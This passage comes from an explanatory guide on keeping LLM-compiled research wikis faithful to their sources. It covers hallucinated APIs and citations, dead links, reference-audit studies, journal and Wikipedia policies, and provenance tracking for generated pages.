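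Models also tend to accept a false name in the request. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that doesn't exist. Of the 17 models tested, 16 treated the package as real, and one of them supplied an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. Similarly, if a parser misread a package name in a paper, the model could write a page of instructions for the misread name.

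### Invented and outdated functions

A model can still invent a function or argument for a real package. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) found that 8.1 to 40 percent of responses used library features that don't exist, depending on the model and the problem set. The models were small or old, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the strongest, so these figures probably overstate the problem for current models.

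Newer models more often confuse things that exist. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. Most wrong answers were real functions from the same library, so a check that looks only for nonexistent names would not catch them.

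Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference, but including the right documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. In an older test, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* that documentation raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls to rarely used cloud services from 38.58 to 47.94 percent. But with a poor search method, the extra text lowered performance on common services by 39.02 points. The writer should therefore get the documentation for the exact functions and version in use.

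### What automatic checks catch

*Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that parses Python code and compares the function calls with a list read from the installed library. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that takes its list from the official Android documentation instead. The paper tests this checker on code in which two models replaced outdated Android functions, and compares it with GPT-5-mini as a judge.

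| Check | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed library (Khati and colleagues) | 200 Python snippets | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Documentation (Tileria and colleagues) | 51 Android tasks, Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| | The same tasks, Codestral | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 51 Android tasks, Qwen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | The same tasks, Codestral | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Neither checker raised a false alarm, but the tests were small. Only 39 of the 200 Python snippets were free of errors, and Khati and colleagues had chosen the faulty ones to match the kinds of error their checker looks for. Their checker found only one of the three calls that used a real function unsuited to the task, such as opening a CSV file with a function for Excel files.

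Measuring how closely generated code resembles a correct version doesn't work either. In the Android test, one snippet with an invented name scored 0.958 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure. For Qwen2.5, the median score was slightly higher for snippets with inventions (0.844) than for those without (0.827).

Automatic checks miss much more on more varied problems. Miranda-Pena and colleagues mainly tested Mypy and Pyright, two programs that look for errors in Python code without running it. The tools they tested caught between 14 and 85 percent of the invented library features. They then read 200 failures from each of three sets of problems and judged that a tool of this kind could catch at most 48.5 to 77 percent. Some of the other failures depended on the input data, so they couldn't be detected without running the code. In one set, the tools flagged 56.7 percent of the failures,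 but only 37.6 percent for the right reason.

Automatic repair can hide an error. The checker by Khati and colleagues corrected the misspelled `np.arrya` to `np.array`, although the task called for `np.mean`. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues had a model repair GPT-4's code for a set of data science problems, the share that ran rose from 76.8 to 85.3 percent, but the share with correct answers rose only from 47.7 to 49.3 percent. For a summary, reporting the problem and returning to the source is better than accepting the nearest version that runs.

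### Code that implements a different method

Papers leave out many details that a programmer needs. *PaperCompiler* (2026), which describes a system for turning papers into code, lists data preprocessing, a model's starting values and evaluation conventions as common examples. Page limits are one reason for these omissions. *Position* (2026) points out that authors often put such details only in the code.

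In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model has to fill in missing details. They had GPT-5.6-Sol expand 20 method descriptions, each lacking one important detail, into full specifications and then write code from each specification.

| Result | Detail missing | Detail supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 70% | 95% |
| Code passes all tests | 45% | 85% |
| Code implements the intended detail | 30% | 90% |

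With the details missing, 14 of the 20 programs ran, but only 6 implemented the method the authors had intended. At least 8 therefore ran without error but used a different one. The sample is small, and the researchers themselves had removed the details.

In a larger test with 163 gaps that programmers had encountered in real papers and repositories, the same model described the right gap in 40.5 percent of cases, and both described and classified it correctly in 16 percent. When the researchers identified the gap for it, the model produced a useful question or named the right file to inspect about 80 percent of the time. "Is anything missing?" is therefore a weak prompt. A fixed list of questions about preprocessing, starting values, training settings and evaluation may work better because it names the likely gaps, although Ma and colleagues did not test one.

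If the authors published their code, it may contain the answer, but it doesn't always match the paper. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* reports an average inconsistency of about 22.4 percent between the descriptions and the code across the 44 bioinformatics projects whose code was still available. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real conflicts between papers and code, and the two best models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7 percent of them.

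The hardest conflicts to find were important steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. A model has to distinguish these from the many routine details that papers reasonably omit. The conflicts that models report are usually real. In a check of 20 papers, 94.1 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's additional reports were correct, as were 85.7 percent of GPT-5's. A reported conflict is therefore worth checking, but when a model finds none, that is weak evidence that the paper and code agree.

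*PaperCompiler* keeps uncertain details explicit and links each requirement to the place in the code that implements it. A summary can do the same with a comment on every line that involves a choice:

```python
epochs = 40      # from the paper
limit = 5        # from clip.py, line 1; the paper gives no value
batch_size = 32  # chosen for this page; not in the paper or its code
```

A batch size of 32 is common, so without a comment saying otherwise, a reader would probably assume it came from the paper. If a choice could change the result, the summary should have a gap marker instead of a value and describe the code as incomplete.

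### Evidence for printed output

Summaries often show program output, such as `[3, 5, 5]` below a call to `clip_scores`, or a training log that ends with "epoch 40, score 85.5". Such output implies that a program ran. Models sometimes write output for programs that never ran, so any output in a summary needs a saved record of the run that produced it.

The record of a run should contain the exact command, fingerprints of the code and input files, the library versions, any random seed, the complete output and any error messages. Software should copy the output from this record into the summary. If the code changes later, its fingerprint will no longer match, and the software should remove the old output until someone runs the code again.

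The page should also state who ran the program. A log from the paper's repository is evidence about the paper's experiment, and the page can quote it like any other source. A run by the wiki's owner shows only what the code did on that computer. If the owner ran the retyped function, the saved output, `[3, 7, 10]`, would be real but would come from the wrong code.

Authors' logs are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83 percent of the work it covered disclosed code, but only 38 percent disclosed seeds and records of runs. It also warns that code that compiles may not reproduce the paper's numbers. If there is no log and a new run would cost too much, the page can show the code with the marker "[Output: no saved run]". It can still quote the paper's reported result if it attributes the result to the authors rather than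 presenting it as program output.

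## Checking that citations exist and support the text

A citation implies that the writer found the statement in the cited work. Suppose the summary of the example paper says "B trains in 2.4 hours" and cites the paper. The paper exists, and the citation has the right title, authors and year, but the paper reports no running time. A tool that only looks up references would pass this citation, so four questions need separate checks.

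| Question | An example that fails | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | A paper that nobody wrote | Look it up in several databases |
| Are its details right? | The example paper with another paper's authors | Compare each detail with the database record |
| Does it support the sentence? | The example paper, cited for "2.4 hours" | Judge the cited passage claim by claim, as for described experiments |
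| Does every sentence that needs a citation have one? | "A averaged 82.0", with no source | List the factual sentences and their citations |

In a compiled summary, software can ensure in advance that most cited sources exist and that their details are correct. The model writes only a short key for each source in a stored collection, and a program rejects unknown keys and prints the title, authors and year from the stored record. Lookups are still necessary when the summary mentions works outside the collection, such as an earlier study whose score a paper quotes.

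### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, either alone or as a necessary part of the evidence. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation whose citations together fully support them. The following passage cites the example paper and its code repository.

| Sentence | Citations | Citations that help | Fully supported? |
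|---|---|---|---|
| B averaged 85.5 over three seeds. | Paper, code | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| A averaged 82.0. | None | None | No |
| Training clips raw outputs to between −5 and 5. | Paper, code | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| B trains in 2.4 hours. | Paper | 0 of 1 | No |
| B averaged 3.5 points more than A. | Paper | 1 of 1 | Yes |

The code contains no scores, so citing it doesn't support B's average. The sentence about clipping needs both citations because the paper mentions the clipping, but only the code gives the limit.

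- Citation precision is 4/6, or 67 percent.
- Citation recall is 3/5, or 60 percent.

The two unsupported sentences lower recall equally, although one is true and the other is invented. Precision alone can also mislead, because deleting only the citation after "2.4 hours" raises it to 80 percent (4/5) but leaves the invented sentence in the text. Deleting the whole sentence gives the same precision and also raises recall to 75 percent (3/4).

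Low recall is common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences.

### Looking up a reference

The procedure below mostly follows İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, an audit of reference lists.

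1. Read the reference from the authors' bibliography file or the publisher's structured data. Use text extracted from a PDF only if neither exists. List web pages, software and datasets separately.
2. If the reference has a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, resolve it and compare the registered title with the cited one.
3. If it has an identifier from the preprint server arXiv, compare the cited title with the paper's first and latest titles, because authors sometimes rename papers.
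4. If neither identifier confirms the work, search for the title in several databases, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
5. Compare the authors, year and venue with the record, even if the identifier and title match.
6. If nothing matches, extract the title again and repeat the search. Then try Google Scholar and the open web.
7. Store the outcome, the records found and any lookups that failed.

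Small differences between titles are normal, so a program needs a rule for near matches. İlter accepts a title if it is at least 85 percent similar to the one in the record, measured by edit distance, and treats 50 to 85 percent as a partial match. Every important word must also have a close counterpart, so a title with one different key term fails. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 90 percent. In real papers, 0.4 percent of citations scored at or below that limit, compared with 50.3 percent of citations that language models generated.

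It is safer to report each detail of a reference separately, because combining them into one score can hide a serious error. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gives the title 60 percent of the weight and the authors and year 20 percent each, and treats a score of 80 or more as confirmed. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors would score exactly 80 and pass. The program compares the set of words in the cited title with the set in the real one, so a correct reference that gives only the first four words of a twelve-word title would score 60 and count as hallucinated.

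| Outcome | What the program found | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The work exists and its details agree | Keep the reference |
| Wrong details | The work exists, but an identifier, author or year is wrong | Correct it from the record |
| Near match | The title resembles that of a real work | Have a person compare the two |
| Not found | Every lookup finished, and nothing resembled the reference | Search by hand |
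| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry was too damaged to search | Try again later |

Near matches deserve as much attention as missing works. İlter found nine "chimeric references", which combined parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cited the paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model improves its own answers. It had the correct arXiv identifier, but the list of authors was invented and the words "with GPT-4" had been added to the title. Looking up the identifier would lead to a real paper and seem to confirm the reference.

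Comparing authors helps only if the search finds the right work. In İlter's audit, an automatic comparison flagged two of the nine chimeric references. Another five had titles so different from the originals that the search didn't find the real works, and the program classed the remaining two as variants of real titles. A person had to read the entries to find those seven.

### Why a missing entry does not prove fabrication

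A database search can miss a real source, because databases often lack workshop papers, theses, technical reports and work in languages other than English. A search can also fail because the parser damaged the title or the service refused the request. Xu and colleagues measured how often such problems cause false alarms. Their program extracted 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at computer science conferences and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking those by hand.

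| Result of the manual check | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real work, correctly cited | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| Website, blog, repository or similar | 490 | 19.4% |
| Untraceable work | 603 | 23.8% |
| Real work with wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |

More than half of the flagged citations were therefore sound. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports similar limits in five available tools. The tools can give useful early warnings, but extraction errors, incomplete records and gaps in the databases make their results inconsistent.

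*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, gives the strictest definition of a hallucinated reference. Repeated manual searches must find no valid record of it, and it must contain details that are verifiably false. An incomplete reference doesn't count if a reader can still identify the work. This definition is suitable for accusing an author, but whoever compiles a summary can be more cautious and leave out any reference that nobody can trace, without calling it fake.

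A checker can also accept a work that doesn't exist, because a database entry doesn't prove that the work is real. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found one such entry, a supposed 2018 article on detecting malicious hardware. Several papers cite it, but its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal's records for that year. A checker should require a publisher's page, a library record or the text itself.

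Asking a model whether a reference looks real is a poor substitute for these lookups. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with online search switched on. On average, the models were right 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Counting invented references in published papers

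*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. A program searched for each title in a local copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic references, which left 2.33 percent unmatched. Better title extraction reduced this to 1.54 percent, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further.

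The researchers estimated the share of invented references by subtracting the rate of ordinary errors from the share still unmatched. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they took that earlier level as the rate of ordinary errors. For example, if 1.0 percent of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4 percent did so in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4 percent.

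| Collection | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. Their data ended in August, so they assumed the trends continued to the end of the year. They also appear to have scaled up the figure for PubMed Central, since they examined only a tenth of its recent papers. They call the total conservative because their method allows for spelling and formatting errors and counts only titles that don't exist, so it would normally miss a real title with invented authors.

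İlter's audit shows that such a count can be badly wrong. Its first version, from January 2026, examined 50 survey papers on language models and reported that 17.0 percent of their citations could not be traced to any source. A reader's question prompted İlter to check the method, and he withdrew the figure in November.

Most of the supposed phantoms came from errors in extracting text from PDFs. The extraction often removed the space after a DOI, so the program treated the following words as part of the identifier. The longer string didn't resolve, and the program labelled the citation a phantom. İlter compared all 939 phantoms with the authors' bibliography files and found a matching reference for 731.

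| What the supposed phantoms were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that a program verified | 652 |
| Works with wrong details, web pages and similar, or references not checked | 42 |
| References that needed manual review, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| No matching reference, probably fragments of tables, captions or broken lines | 208 |

The first version had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the thirteen fabrications. It had flagged hundreds of real works and caught none of the invented ones. Reading the bibliography files instead gave 9,012 checkable references, of which 13 (0.14 percent) were fabricated. İlter made the final judgments with help from an AI assistant, and no second person checked them independently.

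The reported 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the references as independent, while 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers.

#### What the correction means for large audits

Extraction errors and invented citations both produce identifiers that don't resolve and titles that match nothing. Zhao and colleagues' baseline removes extraction errors from their estimate only if those errors stay equally common over time. They read bibliography files for 60.9 percent of the arXiv papers and extracted text from PDFs for the rest. If the share of PDFs grew, or if authors began citing more blog posts and very new preprints, the share of unmatched citations could rise without any invention. Because the estimates for three of the four collections are below 0.4 percent, even a small rise would matter.

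Most of the rise appears to be real. It occurs in all four collections, even though their references were extracted in different ways. On arXiv, fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its exact size, and the figure of 146,932 is best read as somewhere above 100,000, if the baseline held.

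Audits with manual checks found lower rates, but they covered different papers and years.

| Audit | References | Method | Estimated share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million | Rise above the earlier error rate | 0.21–1.91% in August 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million | Manual check of flagged references | 0.03% untraceable, 2020–2025 |
| İlter | 9,012 | Bibliography files and manual review | 0.14%, September 2025 to January 2026 |

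The rate from Xu and colleagues is low partly because it covers leading conferences and includes years before ChatGPT. Among the papers they studied, the share with at least one invalid citation rose from an average of 0.89 percent in 2020–2024 to 1.61 percent in 2025.

These audits matter to a compiled summary because its sources may themselves contain invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and estimated that 85.3 percent of the invented citations remained. A model that accurately copies a paper's account of earlier work can therefore pass on a study that doesn't exist. Any reference copied this way needs its own lookup before it goes on a page.

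### Dead and invented links

Rao and colleagues tested the web links in answers from commercial models with search and from research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. They called a link dead if the page returned an error or they could not reach it. They counted a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page from any date.

| System | Links | Dead | Invented |
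|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, 5 to 18 percent of links were dead and 3 to 13 percent were invented. In a separate test on expert questions, the share of dead links was 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strongest current models are newer than all of these.

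The difference between the last two columns suggests where a system gets its links. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed, which suggests it had found them in an outdated search index. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had no dead links of this kind, so they may have made up some addresses instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

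The Wayback Machine, like databases of papers, has gaps. If a real page disappeared before the Wayback Machine copied it, the page would count as invented, so some of these rates may be too high. Rao and colleagues still call the rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors.

They also built urlhealth, a correction tool that requests each page, checks the Wayback Machine if the page is missing, and labels the link live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. Three models could use it to check and replace their links while answering 435 questions.

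| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true rates with the tool are probably somewhat higher. Between 10 and 20 percent of the links the models proposed were "unknown", often because a site blocked the program. In a sample of 600 unknown links the researchers opened in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. If that share applies here, the rates would rise by one or two percentage points. The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still not live.

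A live link shows only that a page exists. A model that has to replace a dead link may choose any working page on the same subject, and urlhealth would accept it. In a compiled wiki, the program should copy the address from the stored source's record and also link to the frozen copy.

### Real citations for sentences written from memory

A model can cite a real source for a sentence it wrote without using that source. If it writes "B trains in 2.4 hours" from memory and then searches for support, it will find the example paper, which describes B's training. The citation will pass every check that the paper exists and that the citation details are correct.

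If the model had written "B trains for 40 epochs" from memory, the paper would happen to support the sentence, and the summary could keep it. But the citation would wrongly imply that the model took the claim from the paper, and the next sentence the model wrote from memory might be wrong.

Earlier studies of post-rationalization suggest that it is common, and Khan and Bhuyan estimate that it affects about one citation in seven. These studies examine why a model chooses a citation, so they don't measure how many sentences are false.

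Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that tools that retrieve real papers and check references with code almost never invent a reference, but they still get small details wrong and cite real papers that don't support the claims. Zhao and colleagues consider real citations that don't support the claims more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

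The best way to prevent unsourced sentences is to attach the evidence record's identifier while writing each sentence, as the drafting rules require. If an old page has a sentence without a source, the search for one should start from a neutral question that omits the page's number, such as "How long does B take to train?" A second model can answer the question from the stored sources, and a program can compare that answer with the page. If the sources don't contain the answer, the writer should delete the sentence.

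### What compulsory citations encourage

If every factual sentence must have a citation, a program can list the sentences without one, and a reader can look up the evidence for the others. But this requirement can also lead a model to add a citation when it has no evidence, as GPT-5.2 did in Jha and colleagues' test when it had no drafting rules.

Naser tested the effect of asking models for references. Ten models answered questions in four academic fields without search, and programs looked up the 69,557 citations in their answers. The share of citations that did not match a database record well enough to count as confirmed ranged from 11.4 percent (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5). When the prompts did not request references, none of the 3,030 answers to the same questions contained a formal citation.

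Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. This is true in the narrow sense that a model that gives no references can't invent one. But it could still invent facts, which would be harder to detect without citations. It is better to keep requiring citations and let the model say when it has no source, for example with the marker "[Source: none found in the collection]". A program should count these markers separately from missing citations, so that the model gains nothing by hiding the lack of a source.

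All ten models Naser tested produced more unconfirmed references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 models. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 27.6 percent were invalid, compared with 98.8 percent of those dated to 2025. When a template asks for "latest developments", the model should therefore use only stored sources.

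There is also little reason to set citation quotas. In Rao and colleagues' test on expert questions, GPT-5.1 gave about four times as many links per answer as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its share of dead links was twice as high.

### Rules at arXiv, publishers and Wikipedia

arXiv requires authors to report significant use of AI tools that generate text, and it doesn't allow them to list such a tool as an author. Everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of its contents, including incorrect references, however they arose. Authors who submit unchecked model output also risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. The condition, in the words of arXiv's scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson, is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist and comments that a model left in the text.

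Moderators must verify the evidence before imposing any penalty, and authors can appeal, according to TechSpot. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that after the penalty year, a reputable venue must accept a paper before its author can submit it to arXiv. Requiring strong evidence is sensible, because İlter's first program labelled many real works as phantoms.

Journals and conferences mostly rely on disclosure and warnings. Xu and colleagues note that *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE require authors to disclose AI use, and that the ICLR 2026 organizers warned against fabricated citations. But disclosing AI use doesn't verify the references. In Xu and colleagues' survey, which had 94 valid responses, 76.7 percent of reviewers did not thoroughly check references, and 41.5 percent of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

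English Wikipedia goes further and bans most model-written text. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits their use to generate or rewrite article content, because such text often violates the encyclopedia's core policies. Volunteer editors accepted the rule on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. There are two exceptions:

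- Editors may use a model to suggest changes to their own writing if they review each change and the model adds no content. An early version of the guideline allowed "refinements", but the later wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows only "basic copyedits".
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow a separate guideline.

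The guideline warns that even a model's edits to existing prose can change its meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Wikipedia's information page on large language models places the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores model-written text. Other editors may remove the text without identifying a specific error if they are reasonably certain that a model wrote it.

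Invented sources can also get a whole Wikipedia article deleted quickly. *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* (heise online) reports that a rule from August 2025 covers references to books or studies that don't exist and links to unrelated material, such as a paper about a beetle species in an article on computer science. According to the information page, editors can seldom use this procedure because its conditions are technical.

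Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows editors to remove a series of someone's contributions without reviewing each one if that person has a history of adding model-written text and there are further grounds, such as a block for AI use or agreement among editors. Anyone may restore the text, but only after closely reviewing all of it and its sources. Similarly, if one page of a compiled wiki contains invented citations, the wiki's owner could hide everything written in the same run and restore each statement once someone has checked it against its source.

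## Keeping the link to sources when pages are revised

The owner of a compiled wiki can hide everything from one faulty run only if the wiki records which run produced each sentence. Without that record, an invented claim can spread from page to page until other pages seem to support it.

### How a wiki comes to confirm its own error

The false sentence "B averages 87.0" from the summary of the example paper could spread in three steps.

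| Step | What the model reads | What it writes | What it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The paper, with the table headings lost in conversion | Page on B: "B averages 87.0" | The paper |
| 2 | The wiki's pages on A and B | Comparison page: "B averages 87.0, 5.0 points more than A" | The page on B |
| 3 | A new source and both of B's pages | Revised page on B: "B averages 87.0 and leads A by 5.0 points" | The comparison page |

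The page on B now cites the comparison page, which cites the page on B, and the citation to the paper has disappeared. The two pages agree only because both repeat the same misreading of one table, so a health check that looks for contradictions will miss the error. If the model later rereads the paper and correctly extracts 85.5, that value will conflict with both pages, and a repair that follows the majority will delete it.

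### A record of every step

To untangle such a case, the owner needs to know what each run read and wrote. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the consortium that sets rules for the web, provides a vocabulary for these records. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and it can be a person, an organization or a piece of software. The second step above would leave this record:

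| Part of the record | Entry for the comparison page | PROV term |
|---|---|---|
| Input versions | Page on A, version 1; page on B, version 1; a fingerprint of each | Entities that the activity used |
| Run | Start and end times | Activity |
| Model | Exact name and version | Agent |
| Instruction | Fingerprints of the prompt and the rules file | Plan, a kind of entity |
| Output | Comparison page, version 1 | Entity that the activity generated |
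| Checks | Contradictions between pages: passed. Comparison with the paper: not run | Further activities, each with its own result |

The last row should list both the checks the page passed and the checks nobody ran. Here the owner would see from it that no program had compared the page with the paper.

Versions matter because a page changes while its name stays the same. W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, and each version of a wiki page should likewise be its own entity. In PROV's notation, where the first item derives from the second, the three steps are:

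```
wasDerivedFrom(method-B-v1, paper-v1)
wasDerivedFrom(comparison-v1, method-B-v1)
wasDerivedFrom(method-B-v2, comparison-v1)
```

The chain of sources no longer loops and now leads back to the paper, but the claim is still false, so a history of pages is not enough. Under the standard, using something also doesn't prove that the result derives from it, since a painter may mix a color and never apply it to the canvas. Similarly, a log can show that the model had both the paper and an old page in its context, but not which of them supplied the 87.0. Each sentence therefore needs its own link to an evidence record.

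### Support must end at a source

The support for every factual statement must end at an original source, never at another generated page. Pages can link to each other for navigation, but those links don't count as evidence. For a calculated number, the support is the source records and the operation used to calculate it.

A program can enforce this by following each statement's links and rejecting the statement if they end at a wiki page. The comparison page would fail at the second step. To pass, it would have to cite the record for B's mean, which contains 85.5, and the mismatch with 87.0 would be visible.

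Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, follow a similar rule when they audit the notes that AI agents keep about past conversations. They don't accept earlier notes as independent evidence for a new note from the same conversation. They also found that failed citations were often just incomplete. Nearly 60 percent of the notes whose citations did not support them had support elsewhere in the earlier conversation, so it is worth searching the other stored sources before deleting a sentence. After this wider search, 17 to 21 percent of all the notes still lacked support. The verifiers were unreliable even with the wider search. The three models tested, all open-weight and of moderate size, still accepted between 59 and 89 percent of the unsupported notes.

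### The LLM-Wiki loop and its Error Book

LLM-Wiki, the system described in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, adds regular checks and repairs to the compile-once pattern. For each passage of a new source, it goes through the following steps:

1. Select up to five existing pages that seem relevant.
2. Have the model write new or changed pages, links and index entries.
3. Run structural checks by program. These look for links to missing pages, missing sections, badly formed references, changes to pages outside the selection, and indexes that don't match the files.
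4. Have a model look for unsupported facts, and compare a sample of related pages for contradictions.
5. Enter any errors in the Error Book, a file that persists between runs.
6. Repair the structural errors by program and save the update.

Each entry in the Error Book describes an error, its cause, a rule to prevent it and a way to verify the repair. One rule forbids links to pages that are not in the index. The system adds all open rules to the model's prompt for later passages and closes an entry when the error no longer appears on a recheck.

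The system repairs broken links sooner than unsupported facts. According to the published pseudo-code, it saves the update even when the fourth step has found an unsupported fact. A model repairs such errors only after a set number of articles. Until then, the model may read the faulty page while it compiles other passages. Holding the page back until it is repaired would be safer.

The check is also weak because it judges facts against the cited source digest, a condensed version of the source, so an error in the digest could pass. The full original, which the system also stores, would be a better standard.

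The experiments measured how well the system answers questions. On three public sets of 500 questions each, scored by how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones, LLM-Wiki got 0.839, 0.739 and 0.911, compared with 0.819, 0.659 and 0.847 for the strongest competitor. Without the Error Book, its scores fell by 0.034 to 0.040. On a fourth set, about the works of five Chinese prose writers, it did best overall but slightly worse than one competitor on questions that a single document could answer.

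None of these tests measured how faithful the pages are to their sources. Correct answers are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the same model scored 0.456 to 0.638 on the public sets without any documents. The error counts don't measure it either. Unsupported facts made up 5.8 to 12.7 percent of the errors the system detected, but that share depends on how many broken links it also found and excludes any unsupported facts the check missed.

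### Grading the steps in a chain

Raja proposes grading each claim on every step it has passed through. The idea comes from the scholarship on hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that passed from person to person. Scholars recorded each report's full chain of narrators and judged each narrator's reliability. In a wiki, the chain consists of the source, the parser and the models that extract, write and answer.

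Each narrator has a grade in each subject area: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. A new model version starts without a grade. A chain's grade is no higher than its weakest narrator's, and a chain with an unrecorded step is weak at best. A separate check compares the claim's content with the rest of the wiki and by default sends contradictions to a person.

This content check is essential in the example. If the parser that lost the table headings has a good record, "B averages 87.0" will have a chain of reliable narrators. The grade is based on how those narrators usually perform and can't show that one failed this time.

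Agreement between chains can raise a claim's grade, but only if the chains are independent. If n independent chains are each wrong with probability p, they are all wrong with probability pⁿ. For example, two chains that are each wrong 10 percent of the time would both be wrong 1 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to the page on B and the comparison page because they share a paper, a parser and probably a model, so one error can make both wrong. Raja's program checks for shared narrators, model families and original sources. Raja acknowledges that it would still miss cases where two separate sources repeat the same inherited mistake.

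The evaluation used 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, some of which a program had deliberately corrupted. It simulated two parsers, which corrupted 1 and 18 percent of claims, and two writing models, which corrupted 2 and 15 percent. The system quarantined 4,057 of the 14,001 test claims, including every claim with a rejected narrator. Most of these claims were probably sound, since the rejected writing model corrupted only 15 percent of its claims.

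The system correctly learned the grades of three narrators from audits. It never graded the fourth, the parser with the 18 percent error rate, because it had too little evidence about that parser in any subject area. It released at most 4.8 percent of claims, and none of those were corrupted. Its content check relied on overlapping words and could not assess most ordinary prose. This made it impossible to compare the system with a simpler one that released the same share of claims.

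Corroboration worked as programmed on 104 matched pairs of sentences from two independent textbooks, but Raja did not use those books to test whether it would also upgrade claims it shouldn't. The scheme is therefore useful for deciding which claims to check first, but it has not yet been shown to make a wiki more accurate.

### Finding the agent that made the error

In many research systems, some agents search the web, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find which agent introduced an error. The method compares each agent's sentences with the inputs that agent received and sorts the errors into four types.

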